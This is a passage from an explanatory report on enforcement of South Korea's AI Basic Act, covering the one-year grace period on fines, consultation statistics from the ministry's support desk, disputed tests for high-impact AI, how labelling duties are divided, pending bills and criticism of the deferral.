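In practice such a fine is unlikely. Korean administrative law protects people who reasonably rely on what an authority has told them, and a company could point to the ministry's public promise. An earlier guidance period also suggests that the government would not impose fines retroactively. When the guidance period for reporting home leases ended in 2025, the land ministry applied fines to leases signed from 1 June that year.

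Relying on the promise would not help a company whose breach continued after the grace period. If the chatbot still had no notice on the day fines began, the ministry could fine the company for that day's conduct alone.

### When it ends

Some accounts give 22 January 2027 as the date the grace period ends. It is better read as the earliest date on which the ministry could begin fining companies without breaking its promise of "at least" a year. In late October 2026, Park Dong-hae (2026), a reporter for the newspaper Busan Ilbo, still described the period as a minimum of one year in *사내용 AI까지 규제?*

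The ministry does not appear to have announced an extension by early December 2026. No investigations or fines under the Act are known either, but this is weak evidence that none took place, because an inquiry into one company need not become public.

An extension would not be unusual. The guidance period for lease reporting, which began in June 2021, was meant to last one year, but repeated government extensions stretched it to four. Foreign governments and companies watch the AI Basic Act closely, unlike the lease rules, and the ministry may not want its main AI law to go unenforced for that long. Planning for fines in January 2027 is safer, because a company loses little if they come later but could be fined if it counts on an extension that doesn't happen.

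### The support desk

During the grace period, the ministry offered companies advice, consulting and help with the cost of complying. Its support desk opened on the day the Act took effect, at the offices of the Korea AI and software industry association in Seoul, as a photograph in Yoon Hyun-sung's *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'* (2026) shows. Companies can still ask the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact. Lee Kwang-wook distinguishes this procedure from the confirmation scheme for AI products in public procurement, which began in July.

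By September 2026 the desk had received 461 online consultations, according to Jo Byeo-ri's *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026) in the Electronic Times, a technology newspaper. That is about 56 a month. Of the 461, 212 (46%) concerned the transparency duties and 117 (25%) high-impact AI.

These figures are a reasonable guide to what companies find difficult. Transparency probably comes first partly because it affects so many companies. Any business that puts a chatbot on its website may need to give notice, whereas few sell AI for hiring or health care. The number of questions about high-impact AI is more surprising, since the ministry said in January that hardly any current systems qualified. Many of the companies asking may have just wanted to confirm that their systems didn't qualify.

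The figures are almost useless for judging compliance. A company that asks how to label images may never add the label, and one that never contacts the desk may already have good legal advice or may not know the law exists. One company could also account for several consultations. To measure compliance, the ministry would need something like a survey of popular AI services that checked how many gave notice and labelled their output. It could do this during the grace period without opening a formal investigation, because anyone can see what an app displays.

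### What counts as a significant impact

Companies have to judge for themselves whether their AI's effects are significant enough to make it high-impact. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told Jo that people can reach different answers depending on their point of view. Sun wants the test set out in the Act or a binding decree, rather than left to a ministry notice.

At a seminar on 16 November 2026, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, gave examples of AI systems that may or may not count as high-impact (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가*, ZDNet Korea). The Act names loan decisions and hiring, but it is unclear whether it also covers systems that set insurance premiums, trade shares for a customer or are used for other personnel decisions. Each of these could change someone's life considerably. Kang argued only that companies should be able to predict whether such systems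 count as high-impact, not that all of them should count.

Human involvement makes the judgement harder. If an employee looks at an AI-generated credit score before deciding on a loan, someone has to work out how much the score influenced the decision. Kang said that some companies were considering their own "medium-risk" category, which the law does not contain, for services that might harm consumers without being high-impact. This is sensible, but they are considering it because they cannot tell where the law's categories end.

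Companies that build AI for their own use pose a further problem. The ministry treats a bank that buys a loan-assessment system as a user. A bank that builds its own is hardly a user, since it has not received the system from anyone, but it might argue that it is not an operator either, because it provides customers with loans, not AI. Kang warned that on this reading the bank would not have to tell applicants that AI had assessed them, and people who do not know this will find it hard to challenge the result.

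The Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, raised the opposite problem in the first of 19 requests it submitted to the ministry in October. When a company builds AI for its own staff and shares it with affiliates, the sharing might count as providing the AI, because each affiliate is a separate legal entity. The federation asked the ministry to treat such use as internal unless the AI is high-impact. That exception makes the request compatible with Kang's, since the ministry could exempt a tool that summarises meetings and still cover one that decides on loans.

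The definition of generative AI refers to AI that imitates the structure and characteristics of its input data. Park Dong-hae reports the federation's concern that this could include systems that only produce a score or a probability. A shop's recommendation system might then need advance notice and labels, although nobody would mistake its output for a person's work. The federation proposed limiting the term to AI made to produce content such as text, pictures and video.

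### Who has to label

The labelling duty falls on both the developer of a model and the company that builds a service on it, but the Act does not divide the work between them. Suppose a design app in Seoul uses an image model from another company. The model's developer can embed an invisible mark as the image is made. The app's company can show a visible notice but may be unable to change the model.

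Under the ministry's guidelines, an operator that chooses an invisible mark must also tell people at least once, in text or speech, that AI generated the output. Jo reports complaints that this makes invisible marks almost pointless, since the company has to give a visible or audible notice anyway. The requirement does make invisible marks less convenient, but without the notice, someone looking at a picture couldn't tell from the mark that AI generated it.

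A bill from Ahn Cheol-soo, a lawmaker in the opposition People Power Party, would divide the duty. Developers would mark output in machine-readable form, and service providers would mark it in a form people can recognise, according to Ahn Se-jun. In the example, the model's developer would embed the mark and the design app would display the notice, which matches what each company can do. The bill would not address the film producer who removes a label before release.

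Another bill, from Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party, would exempt simple editing such as colour correction or generating a background. The exemption is easy to justify for colour correction but harder for generated backgrounds, because a picture of a real politician in front of an invented riot could mislead people more than a wholly artificial one.

Companies also disagree about who should manage the risks of high-impact services. The federation argues that this should be the responsibility of a business that turns a general-purpose tool into such a service. The guidelines already partly do this by treating such a business as a developer. But the business may need technical information that only the original developer has, and the original developer currently only has to make an effort to provide it. The federation wants to require the original developer to share this information, in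 exchange for dropping the duty to publish it. That would help businesses that build on the model, but applicants and patients would lose one of their few ways of finding out how a company manages the risks.

### Will the rules be settled before fines begin?

If fines begin in January 2027, companies will probably not have enough time to study the government's revised guidelines on high-impact AI. The government has started the revision and aims to publish in January, but may not do so until as late as June, according to the newspaper Seoul Shinmun (2026) in *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”*. Even if it publishes in January, companies would have only days or weeks to study the new criteria before the first year ends. The guidelines would also not bind a court.

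Two ministry notices were also late. The ministry published a draft on the duties of high-impact operators in March 2026 and another on safety measures for the largest models in July. It had not finalised either by late October.

The labelling bill is even less certain. It was in committee in September, and it competes with many other AI bills. Lawmakers introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about the first 29 months of the current Assembly, compared with 170 in all four years of the previous one, according to Kim Dong-won's *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (2026). The parts of the last amendment that needed new detail in the decree took effect almost seven months after the Assembly passed them. On that timetable, a bill passed at the end of December 2026 would apply from late July 2027.

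The bill fits the government's plans. On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates AI policy across ministries, adopted principles for future legislation. It prefers amending existing laws to writing new ones, and clarifying companies' current duties to adding more. The bill would do both by dividing the labelling duty.

How much the delay matters depends on the duty. A company unsure about labelling or Article 34 would normally receive an order before any fine, and would learn from the order what the ministry expected. The threshold tests for appointing a domestic representative are mostly numerical, so few foreign companies should be unsure whether they must appoint one. Advance notice is more difficult because the ministry can impose a fine without first issuing an order. The duty to give notice can also depend on whether a system is high-impact or generative, which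 remains unsettled.

Such a company would have some protection, because under the general statute an authority cannot fine someone who had good reason to believe that their conduct was lawful. A company that had asked the support desk and kept the answer would have a much better case than one that had guessed. A company in doubt also has good reason to give the notice even if the law turns out not to require it, since one sentence on a screen is easy to add.

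The ministry could avoid most of this difficulty by starting with the clear cases. In January, it could begin fining companies for missing representatives and for chatbots with no notice. It could wait until the revised guidelines had been out for six months before enforcing anything that depends on high-impact status. The grace period is only a policy, so this would not require a change in the law.

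### The critics of the deferral

Civic groups and Min object that the deferral removes the law's force. Min argues that the maximum fine is already low and that the deferral also removes the immediate threat of punishment. Min concludes that meaningful oversight of AI in Korea will have to come from privacy law.

The government says companies need time to adapt to a new law. Some companies welcome this. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, praised Korea's choice to favor guidance over punishment in the first year as an example for other countries, Shim Jae-min (2026) reported in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. AWS sells AI services in Korea and benefits from lenient enforcement, so its praise is weak evidence that the approach works.

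Min was writing about the September draft and expected a "multi-year" suspension of fines. The ministry has so far committed to only one year, so the criticism looks somewhat overstated. In another respect, the criticism is stronger now than when Min made it. The September draft would have let investigations and orders continue, but in January the ministry deferred investigations too. Since an order to suspend a service can cost far more than 30 million won, the ministry gave up more deterrence by deferring investigations than by deferring fines.

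The government's argument that companies need time to adapt would also be more persuasive if the rules had been ready. A company can use a year to build a risk management system if it knows what the system must include. Han Sang-yong (2026) of the news agency Yonhap reports in *AI기본법 후속 개정안 시행* that in July, halfway through the year, start-ups were still complaining that the criteria were vague.

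Companies raised the opposite objection in 2025, arguing that deferring fines alone would not protect them from malicious complaints or from the damage an investigation could do to their brands.

The ministry largely answered this objection in January, when it limited investigations to exceptional cases. Companies whose products could plausibly be involved in a death or a serious violation of rights are less protected from investigation, but the public has the strongest claim to an investigation in those cases. The ministry also cannot stop a dissatisfied customer from going to a newspaper, or a hospital from asking a supplier for proof that it complies with the Act.
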